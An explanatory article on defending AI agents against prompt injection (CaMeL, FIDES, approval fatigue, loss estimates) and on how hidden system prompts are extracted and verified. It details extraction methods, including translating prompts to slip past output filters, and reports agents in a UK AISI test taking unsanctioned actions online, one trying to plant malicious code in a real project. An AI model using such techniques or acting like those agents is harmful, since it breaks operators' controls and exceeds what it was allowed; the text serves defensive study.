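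These restrictions also help when there is no attacker. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills. As Willison recounts in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute knows of no resulting harm. A block on outside connections would have stopped this behaviour.

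### Asking a person

Human confirmation can fail because people who approve many harmless requests stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. Anthropic calculated that its auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

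Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it was making auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans. Testers may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, the result counts against any design that relies on frequent approvals. Auto mode alone would let through 11 of every 100 such commands, and adding the human reviewer would reduce that only to about 9.5 if the two checks fail independently.

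Confirmation should work better when requests are rare and the person has a separate way to check them. A firm that changes suppliers' bank details only a few times a year has time to phone the supplier each time.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Broad restrictions prevent useful work as well as attacks. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) welcomed a paper whose designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks in return for better security. An agent can keep more of its usefulness if its developers control how outside data can affect each action. Willison suggested the basis for this in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which separates the model that directs tools from a model that reads untrusted text.

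Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on that separation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts: a privileged model that produces a plan, a quarantined model without tools, and an interpreter that runs the plan and enforces rules. In the invoice example, they could work as follows.

1. The privileged model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It generates a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch this week's invoices, extract each supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account and pay it.
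2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them as variables whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads each message and returns the name and amount. The attacker's note may make it return false values. It cannot make the system change the merchant's bank details, because the plan contains no such step.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions, so an amount taken from an email still counts as untrusted after the quarantined model has extracted it.
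5. Before each tool call, a rule examines the arguments and their tags. The firm could require that account numbers come from its own records. If a call breaks the rule, the interpreter can block it or, as TechSpot notes, ask the user to confirm it.

Because the plan is fixed, outside text cannot add an action to it, but can still influence which of the planned branches the program takes. The tags and rules address a different danger, that a permitted action may carry the wrong data.

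*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example of that danger. An agent's plan is to read a user's private notes and an email from the attacker, have the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and send the reply to the attacker. An injected instruction makes the quarantined model quote the notes. The attacker then receives private data even though every step follows the plan. A rule on who may read the notes can block the message, but an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests may still learn something from them.

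The protection therefore depends on the rules the developer writes. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a rule lets the agent send a message to an address taken from an untrusted email, as long as the message's subject and body are trusted. That may suit a harmless standard notice, but it would be a poor rule for a confidential report, because an attacker could choose who receives it.

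### What CaMeL costs, and where it fails

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. He et al. later ran CaMeL on Qwen3-4B, where it cut the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 1.7%. The defended agent completed 57.7% of user tasks without attacks and 37.1% under attack, compared with 61.9% and 44.5% for the undefended agent. An attacker may still reach a goal by corrupting a value in a step already in the plan, so a success rate above zero does not contradict CaMeL's guarantee.

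CaMeL reduced task completion more in a test of agents that delegate work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues used AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multistep professional tasks, and excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as specified. When every agent used CaMeL, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns.

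CaMeL's guarantee also does not automatically extend to a group of agents. In one experiment with three agents, all running CaMeL, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent returned the records, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request, including the untrusted data, as trusted instructions from its user. It then generated a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

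Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the tags attached. On their adapted version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across cases was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it alone and 0.0% with their change. They ran these tests without any rules about data, so the figures measure the effect of the fixed plans, not protection against leaks through permitted messages.

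Some requirements are also hard to express as a check on a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before an agent finishes. Their extension of CaMeL checks the whole plan before it runs and can reject one that does neither. CaMeL normally checks each call as it happens, so the agent may complete much of the work before a later step breaks a rule.

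### FIDES: planning while the data stays hidden

A fixed plan is awkward when the right next step depends on what a message contains. For example, a user might ask the agent to check recent mail for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. Microsoft's FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, lets the main model choose its steps as it goes but hides untrusted results from it.

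1. The agent fetches the messages. The software labels their contents untrusted and replaces them with variable names, so the main model can refer to the text without reading it.
2. The main model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, whether the messages contain a meeting request. The software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The main model sees that answer and decides what to do. An attacker can cause a false "yes", but one bit of information cannot carry an instruction to forward the mailbox.
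4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with the variable's name, and the software fills in the details. An attacker may have falsified them, but cannot turn the calendar entry into a bank transfer.

FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text based on both:

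{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

The software can block a tool call if untrusted text influenced the choice of action or if anyone who would receive the data isn't allowed to read it. If the labels and rules are correct, this prevents the agent from directly copying private data to the wrong person. However, someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little from its choices.

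Costa and colleagues tested several versions of an agent built on GPT-4o. The completion rates below are unweighted averages of their results without attacks in AgentDojo's four settings.

| Agent | Successful injections | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 0 | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 50.0% |

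The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding the data let the agent do some of the work that the rules would otherwise have blocked. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent (50.0% against 41.9%), but both agents were under the same rules. FIDES's completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary agent without rules. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1 and no rules, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than the basic agent.

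The zeros for FIDES with rules exclude three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic check counted as successes, which the researchers removed after reviewing them by hand. Across the experiments, they excluded cases where the software had blocked the action, where the rules allowed it, or where the attack changed only some text, although a hijacked summary can still mislead its reader. The researchers also knew where the attacks would appear when they labelled the data, because they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company has to label its data without that knowledge. The tested version of FIDES also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers.

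Many of the failures came from tasks that FIDES should block. Some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. A rule against letting outside text direct payments will block real bills as well as fraudulent ones. The invoice assistant has the same problem, because every invoice is an outsider's request for money. The firm cannot tell from better labels whether it owes the money, but it might be able to tell by checking the invoice against its purchase orders.

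### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

OpenAI and OWASP advise developers to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. When Anthropic introduced Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk. Since then, the attack success rates in system cards have fallen steeply, to 0.1% per attempt for Fable 5.1 on one benchmark, and some Anthropic staff have become much more confident. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison in summer 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

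Anthropic cites a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. In 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. In a public challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant, which used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded.

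Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but wants more independent confirmation before calling the problem solved. His caution is justified. Even if 4% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 72 would contain none about 5% of the time. The 6,000 emails tested only one assistant with one secret, and many came from amateurs. Willison also doubts that auto mode could recognise every malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the task.

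He is more optimistic about changes to the system around the model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he wrote that CaMeL had ended a period of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution. But CaMeL and FIDES only guarantee that certain data will not control certain actions, which is a narrower problem than the phrase "prompt injection" suggests. The user still depends on the model or an outside check for whether a summary is accurate or an invoice is genuine.

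The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Falling attack success rates are good evidence that training works, and developers should use the most resistant model they can, but those rates do not show that an operator can safely give that model unlimited powers.

### How low a failure rate is low enough?

The answer depends on the action. If *N* hostile messages reach an agent in a year, a share *p* of them succeed and each success costs *L*, the expected annual loss is

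*N* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose 1,000 hostile emails a year reach the invoice assistant and 0.1% succeed. The firm can then expect one hijacking a year. If the agent only sorts mail, the firm loses a few minutes correcting a mistake. If the agent can send a $40,000 payment, the firm can expect to lose $40,000. A limit that stops the agent after it has paid out $500 would reduce the expected loss to $500, even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

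Training alone would achieve the same reduction only if it cut the success rate 80-fold, to one in 80,000. Even if attempts were independent, testers would need about 240,000 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, and published tests are far smaller.

Some losses, such as the disclosure of a customer's medical record, cannot easily be capped. A low attack success rate is therefore a weak reason to give an agent access to such data when its job does not require it.

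A failure rate of 0.1% is probably tolerable when the invoice assistant sorts mail or drafts payments. It may be tolerable for small payments to accounts the firm has already verified, if the software enforces a total limit. It is too high for changing bank details.

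## How are hidden system prompts extracted, and how is a real one told from an invented one?

A chatbot's user can often recover its system prompt, even if the chatbot has no tools. An operator can choose not to give a model a payment tool, but has to put the model's instructions in its context window for it to follow them. The attacker also has to work out whether the extracted text is real, because a model can invent a plausible system prompt and an outsider usually has no true copy to compare it with.

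### Why a model can repeat its instructions

Models routinely copy, summarise and translate text from the context window. An attacker who asks for the system prompt in French relies on the same skill as a user who pastes in a contract and asks for a French version. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) attributes extraction mainly to training that teaches models to follow users' instructions precisely but includes too few examples of malicious instructions.

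Attackers can extract a system prompt even when the model receives it marked separately from the user's message, as Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, recovered nearly all the text of 86% to 95% of the prompts they tried on these models.

### Five ways to get the text

The simplest way to extract a hidden system prompt is to ask the model for it. Zhang and colleagues wrote five such requests by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. Attacking one prompt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

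An operator can block replies that contain passages from the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever the model's output shared five consecutive words with the prompt, and this stopped their original attack completely on three models. But an attacker can ask for the prompt in an altered form, such as a translation, and convert it back. Using this method, they got past the filter for an average of 72% of prompts on Llama-2-chat-70B and 35% on the smaller Vicuna-33B. They got past it for almost none on Alpaca-7B, the smallest model, because it could not carry out the alteration.

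A third method uses a program to search for an effective query. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, collected sample system prompts and ran them on an open model, whose weights they could inspect. If a sample prompt *e* consists of the tokens *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the probability that query *q* makes the model output an exact copy is

P(*e* | *e*, *q*) = P(*e*₁ | *e*, *q*) × P(*e*₂ | *e*, *q*, *e*₁) × … × P(*e*ₙ | *e*, *q*, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ₋₁).

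The program changes the query's tokens to raise this probability across all the samples. It first targets the opening tokens of each prompt, then longer and longer passages, because a model that has started copying a prompt tends to continue. The attacker then sends several optimised queries to the real target and keeps the longest text that two replies share.

Hui and colleagues tried this on 50 applications hosted on Poe, a chatbot platform. With four queries optimised on Llama-2, they recovered the exact prompt, ignoring punctuation, from 68% of the applications. They recovered it from 42% with a single query, and from 20% with the handwritten requests from Zhang and colleagues. They chose applications with public prompts so that they could check the results. Developers who publish a prompt have little reason to protect it, so the rate may be lower for the 55% of Poe applications whose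 prompts are confidential. Hui and colleagues say that confidentiality made no difference, but they tested this only on an application of their own.

An attacker can also train a model to write the queries. *PrivAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding an open model according to how closely the target's reply matches the hidden prompt. Unlike PLeak, which needs the weights of the model that answers its queries during the search, PrivAgent can train against a model whose weights are hidden. Nie and colleagues report a 100% success rate on applications from OpenAI's GPT Store. Calculating the reward requires the true prompt, which an attacker has during training but not when attacking a stranger's application, so the reliability of such a figure depends on how the extracted prompts were checked.

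Finally, an attacker can reconstruct a prompt without asking for it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Output2prompt works backwards from a model's replies to fixed questions, and PRSA also tries to match the style and wording of the replies. A filter for copied passages won't catch either method, because neither needs the model to repeat its prompt, but the attacker gets only a guess at what the instructions do, often a poor one. Li and colleagues tried PRSA on an inventory assistant whose prompt named three tools and told the model to forecast demand when stock fell below ten units. PRSA returned a generic outline with blanks and none of the prompt's key terms.

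### What counts as a successful extraction

Zhang and colleagues could measure success because they supplied the hidden prompts themselves. They used 500 instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, and a curated list of 153 prompts that assign a role, such as food critic. They tested 11 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-2-chat, and the open models Alpaca and Vicuna.

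Their stricter measure, exact match, requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. Approximate match allows for small differences. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily without gaps, and requires

length of the shared sequence ÷ length of the true prompt ≥ 90%.

Each success rate is the share of prompts the attacker recovered. For each prompt, the attacker could send up to 105 requests (15 on GPT-4) but had to settle on one guess. Averaged over the three sources, the approximate success rate ranged from 67.9% on Alpaca-7B to 95.2% on Llama-2-chat-70B, with GPT-4 at 86.0%. Exact matches were less common, at 63.3% on GPT-4. The models were from 2023 and had no instruction to keep the prompt secret.

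Both measures check only whether the true text is in the guess, so a guess that also contains invented sentences can pass. The additions can even reverse the meaning. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify meetings and summarise them, while a false copy tells it to refuse to do each of these things. The false copy contains 20 of the original's 21 words in the right order, so it would count as an approximate match. A faithful paraphrase in a different format scored far lower on the word-overlap measures that Li and colleagues tested.

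### Checking a guess without the true prompt

An attacker who doesn't have the true prompt can check an extraction by comparing it with others. If different requests produce the same unusual details, the model is probably copying them from its context window, because an invented prompt is likely to change from one reply to the next.

Suppose an attacker sends three requests to a travel company's chatbot and gets these texts:

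- **A:** Help customers of Larkspur Travel. Never quote flight prices. Reply in three sentences or fewer.
- **B:** Help customers of Larkspur Travel. Never quote flight prices. Reply in three sentences.
- **C:** You are a friendly travel assistant. Help customers plan trips and be polite.

B contains 13 of A's 15 words in the same order (87%). C shares only "help customers" with either text, or 13% of A's words. This gives the attacker more reason to trust A and B than C, especially because a model is unlikely to invent the same rule about flight prices twice. If A is the true prompt, B falls just short of the 90% threshold for an approximate match.

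Zhang and colleagues used a classifier for this judgment instead of a fixed overlap rule. They collected 16,000 extractions of prompts they knew and trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to estimate how much of the true prompt each one contained, given the other extractions of the same prompt. The classifier averages its estimates over different orderings of the other extractions, and the attacker keeps the extraction with the highest average.

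The group measured the classifier's precision, the share of guesses it accepted that were correct. In the main results, precision was above 90% on all three sources for every model except Alpaca-7B, where it was 80%. These figures are high partly because most of the guesses were correct to begin with. On Llama-2-chat-70B, an attacker who accepted every guess would have been right 95% of the time. Alpaca-7B is a better test because only 68% of its guesses were correct overall. The classifier helped there, but one in five of the guesses it accepted was still wrong.

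In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues also extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and translated the results back into English. The versions agreed with one another and closely matched a prompt that an Anthropic employee had posted publicly, but they lacked three of its sentences and had an extra one about not opening links. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed the prompt since the post. The extra sentence makes that plausible, but the versions would also agree if the model had left out the same three sentences each time.

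Hui and colleagues suggest a different check, which is to give the recovered prompt to a model and see whether its answers resemble the target's. They suggest several runs because answers vary. For a fair comparison, the attacker also needs to know which model the target uses. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the model from its answers, choosing among six, and were right in 71.7% of 60 cases. Random guessing would be right in about 17%.

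Similar behaviour is still weak evidence of similar wording, because two quite different prompts can produce the same answer to an easy question. In tests on agents, Li and colleagues found that prompts recovered by older methods led to text resembling the original agent's, but most failed to reproduce its actions. A behavioural check therefore works best on unusual cases, such as asking the travel chatbot for a flight price.

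### Newer models, mixed results

By May 2025, handwritten requests still worked on OpenAI's newer models, though less reliably. Das and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and three small open models with prompts they supplied. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how closely two texts' embeddings point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|).

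A value of 1 means the same direction, and an extraction counted as successful at 0.9 or above. The table shows the share of prompts extracted with no added defence, from the least to the most successful of three kinds of request.

| Hidden prompts | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short multilingual prompts | 86.0–98.5% | 44.5–67.5% |
| Short role descriptions | 96.9–99.2% | 28.7–40.9% |
| Longer, more detailed prompts | 45.5–87.0% | 63.0–80.0% |

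In tests by Das and colleagues, GPT-4.1 revealed long prompts more often than short ones with all three kinds of request, which contradicts their conclusion that short prompts are easier to extract on every model they tested. GPT-4.1 revealed short prompts less often than GPT-4 did, which suggests that newer training helped, but the rates were still far too high for an operator to count on a prompt staying secret.

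### Coding agents as attackers

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to extract system prompts. They first asked Claude Code for its own system prompt, and it complied. Its subagents, which handle tasks such as searching files and planning, initially refused to give theirs, but the main agent obtained them by varying its approach. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens.

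The researchers then built a system that chooses among 28 approaches, half of them single requests and half conversations that lead up to the request gradually. It scores each approach as

average success so far + √2 × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*),

where *N* is the total number of attempts and *n* is the number made with that approach. The second term is large for an approach the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps exploring instead of repeating whatever worked first. It learns from the replies alone and needs no access to the target's weights.

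This adaptability helped mainly against resistant models. In a test with a known prompt and three attempts per model, Raccoon, an older collection of handwritten requests, did better than Just Ask on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash. The two were nearly equal on Claude Sonnet 4. Just Ask was slightly ahead on GPT-4o, scoring 0.727 for similarity to the true prompt, compared with 0.701 for Raccoon.

In the best-known result, Zheng and colleagues report that the agent extracted system prompts from all 41 models it reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. The 41 included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zheng and colleagues didn't have the true prompt for most of the models, so they measured how well the replies agreed with each other. They calculated the similarity between replies to the same approach and between replies to different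 approaches, averaged the two, and counted 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. The success rate falls from 100% at that threshold to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85.

### How strong is the agreement check?

The most convincing evidence comes from the few products whose prompts the researchers could obtain another way. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the one its developer, xAI, had published. The prompt they extracted from one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to a version that others had recovered from the program's files. For two open-source coding tools, the similarity was 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.671 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Coding agents can therefore recover the substance of some real system prompts.

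The check is weak for most of the 41 models. Agreement makes random invention less likely, but a model may describe itself in the same general terms every time because of its training. If the travel chatbot had produced text C three times, the copies would agree perfectly, but a model could have made up everything in them for any travel company.

Zheng and colleagues' worked example has this problem. Two replies name the same developer, list being helpful, harmless and honest as principles, and decline harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, which the researchers treat as a high-confidence successful extraction. Yet almost any assistant could give such a description without a system prompt. The researchers classified 68% of the extractions as containing only basic identity and generic guidance like this, 29% as having detailed structure and specific rules, and 2% (Grok alone) as containing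 the actual wording.

Some models may not have had a hidden prompt to reveal, because developers who reach a model through a service like OpenRouter normally write the system prompt themselves. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a verbatim document. The researchers rated that attempt as partial. A later five-turn conversation drew out a fuller description, and they rated it as a success. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer in at least some replies, and StepFun's Step3 named three different developers depending on the approach. A company is unlikely to put a competitor's name in its own system prompt, so these claims probably came from the training data, as the researchers suggest, and not from a prompt in the context window.

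The way an agent asks for a system prompt can also lead the model to invent one. The 11-turn conversation with GPT-5.2-Codex ended with a request for a complete template, presented as a fictional example. Zheng and colleagues say the result mirrors the structure of the real prompt, but they had no real prompt to compare it with.

They defend the agreement check by reporting a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt. They measured this only in cases with a known prompt, so it is not evidence of what happens when there is none. Their controlled test of defences has a related weakness, because they based its "hidden" prompts on the descriptions they had extracted earlier. A model could match such a prompt fairly well just by describing its usual behaviour. A better control would be to question a model with an empty system prompt and see whether its replies still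 reach the 0.7 threshold.

The paper also reports its scores inconsistently. The full results list both kinds of agreement for every model, but the caption says the researchers recorded agreement within one approach for only two models and agreement between approaches for 32. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt, their score measures agreement and not accuracy. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's claim that the system consistently achieves "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" across the 41 models.

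### Long prompts and agents

The system prompts of current products can run to thousands of tokens and include tool descriptions and step-by-step procedures. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested extraction on GPT-4o using 150 system prompts that ranged from about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. A handwritten attack was less accurate when the prompts were longer and more structured. It was also less accurate when the software hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed the attacker only the final answer.

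In the researchers' own method, the attacker starts with a template of the parts a system prompt usually has and asks the model about one part at a time. After each reply, the attacker compares the text recovered so far with the template to choose the next question. The researchers listed each true prompt's key terms, such as its role, tools and restrictions, and measured the share that the attacker recovered. The new method recovered 30.9% on average, compared with 20.0% for the best older method.

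Extraction was harder from agents that operate a phone, browser or computer, because an attacker mostly sees clicks and typed text instead of full replies. The researchers put their requests on web pages that the agents viewed. Across six agents, the older attacks recovered none of the key terms in most tests. The new method recovered 4.0% to 76.9% of the terms, depending on the agent.

A template can also lead the model to invent text for sections that the real prompt may not have. The method changes course when the text keeps growing but the direction of the search stays the same, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of fabrication. Some invented text still gets through. Their extraction from the inventory assistant contained all the key terms and scored 100%, but it also included instructions to consider seasonality, supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, none of which the real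 prompt mentions. An attacker without the original could not have told from that score which instructions were real.

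## Does it matter if a system prompt leaks?

The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it and whether anything besides the model enforces the prompt's rules. Many system prompts contain nothing an attacker could use, but a few contain passwords.

### What leaked prompts contain

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sent extraction queries to 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and judged that 1,064 (89%) leaked their prompts. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm the text. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten replies to the same query gave consistent text and two reviewers agreed. A model can repeat the same made-up text in all ten replies, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

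All the leaked prompts described the application's task and rules, which Yang and colleagues say is enough to clone it. About 5.1% of the prompts also revealed workflows and tool details, 4.7% contained material from private documents, and 2.9% gave personal details such as the developer's home address. Only 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access secrets. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt included a key to a mapping service, which a stranger could have used at the developer's expense.

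Even a prompt without secrets can be worth protecting. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a company's prompt may give it more of an advantage than the model does, as *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) argues. *PSM* (2025) points to online marketplaces that sell prompts.

A leak can also help an attacker plan a harmful tool call. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that let attackers use details from its prompt to misuse a web-reading tool and steal sensitive configuration files.

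### The case against relying on secrecy

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. On this view, the mistake is storing a password where a model can repeat it, or letting a model decide what each user may do. OWASP adds that hiding the exact wording achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application.

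The Windsurf case supports both arguments. The leaked details helped the attacker, but the tool would have been poorly protected even if the prompt had stayed hidden.

### Three prompts for one company

Suppose Larkspur Travel, the invented company from the extraction example, could give its chatbot one of three prompts.

A leak hardly matters if the system prompt only sets the chatbot's tone, for example by telling it to be friendly, avoid jargon and keep its replies short. Anyone can work that out from a few replies.

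Suppose a chatbot's system prompt forbids refunds over $200, but the refund tool accepts any amount. Someone who reads the prompt learns that there is a limit to get around. But a customer who has never seen it can still ask for $900, and the company loses the money if the model approves the refund, so keeping the prompt secret does not fix the problem. If the tool's code rejects refunds above $200, neither a leak nor a hijacked model can raise the limit.

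Keeping the limit secret still has some value, because a customer who knows it may hold out for the full $200. Larkspur could protect that information too by having separate software calculate each offer, so that the limit never enters the context window.

**A database password** lets anyone who extracts it and can reach the database read customers' bookings without using the chatbot again. OWASP is right that the password should not have been in the system prompt, but the leak still gives the attacker access. Larkspur would have to change the password and store the new one in the software that runs the database tool, since the model only needs to call the tool.

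OWASP's argument is therefore a good guide to what developers should fix, but OWASP understates the harm a leak can do before then.

### Why OWASP broadened the entry

According to Invicti, the old name, System Prompt Leakage, suggested a narrow problem, that of an attacker learning the system prompt. The 2026 name, Hidden Context Exposure, also covers other hidden context, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policies. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines *prompt extraction* to include hidden information in the context beyond the system prompt.

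SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes an attacker who extracts only tool descriptions. These contain no password, but they reveal the tools' names and the details each call requires, which makes an effective injection easier to write. OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, and its severity scale runs from informational to critical. Larkspur's tone instructions would be at the bottom of that scale and its database password at the top.

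Every customer may get the same system prompt, but retrieved documents vary and can contain private information. If the operator has to assume that users can discover anything in the hidden context, the software should retrieve only what the current user is allowed to read. SecureFlag also recommends keeping access rules out of tool descriptions.

### The Claude Fable 5 leak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within about a day, someone using the name Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as its full system prompt, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. AlphaSignal counts 1,585 lines, while Sankrityayan's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (2026) describes a "near-complete copy" with 3,826. The counts may differ because of formatting or because more than one version was circulating.

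Outsiders can check part of the leaked text because Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps. But Anthropic leaves out the tool descriptions, and a forum post, *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, counts 22 of them in the leaked text. A match with the published prompt would therefore be evidence only that the core is genuine, since a forger could have copied that part and invented the rest.

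Some evidence suggests that the real hidden context is longer than the published prompt. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked the later Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which its published prompt doesn't mention. The reply described rules for using the tool. According to that reply, the rules came from one of several additional blocks, and others covered memory, web search and file creation. This is the model's own account, so it doesn't authenticate the leaked wording. In April, Willison had also obtained a list of Claude's tools and their descriptions by asking for it.

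### What published prompts show about secrecy

Anthropic publishes old prompts as well as current ones, so outsiders can follow its decisions. Willison found that Fable 5.1's prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics. It appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and he doubts this was a coincidence. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) also argues that changes between versions reveal product design decisions.

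Publishing the prompts therefore has a drawback, but Anthropic evidently finds it acceptable for these apps. Publication also lets users see the rules that shape the answers they get. However, Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, and its main asset is its models, which nobody can copy from a prompt. A small company that has built its product around someone else's model has more to lose from a leak.

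Even a valuable prompt may not stay useful for long. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic made the cut because its newer models work better with shorter prompts. A competitor who obtained the old prompt would have instructions written for older models.

### Telling the model not to disclose

The easiest defence is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to keep its instructions secret. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined had such a line, so it often fails. To measure how much it helps, we would also need to know what share of the applications that did not leak had one.

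Controlled tests of defensive instructions have had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced the similarity between extracted and true prompts by only 6.0% on average across four leading models. A detailed list of known attack types reduced it by 18.4%. Li and colleagues found that an instruction greatly weakened the attacks they tested, but they had not designed any of those attacks to get past a defence. An instruction may therefore stop a casual attacker but is unreliable against one who adapts.

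Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini tested this on a much wider range of models in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026). They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with strict orders never to reveal it, and had an AI agent directed by a researcher try to extract it. The agent succeeded at least once on 296 of 363 models. Of the rest, 17 were unusable and 50 did not reveal the code. The experiment did not measure how often an attempt succeeds, and a model might be less likely to reveal the code if the prompt called it a password.

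Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. They measured the share going to the defensive instruction:

attention to the instruction ÷ (attention to the instruction + attention to the attacker's query).

This share tended to be lower in successful attacks, starting with the first token of the reply. The pattern appeared in three small open models, but this correlation does not prove that the shift in attention causes the leak.

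### Filters and PromptKeeper

An output filter checks a reply before the user sees it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simple program that blocked replies containing known secret values. The program allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. This works well for a long password, which should never appear in a normal reply, but it is impractical for a $200 refund limit, because the filter would also block replies about $200 hotels. Filters that match exact text can also miss translated or otherwise altered copies, as the extraction experiments showed.

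PromptKeeper avoids relying on exact wording by measuring how predictable the reply is when the system prompt is in the context window. For system prompt *p*, user message *q* and a reply with tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it calculates the average log probability:

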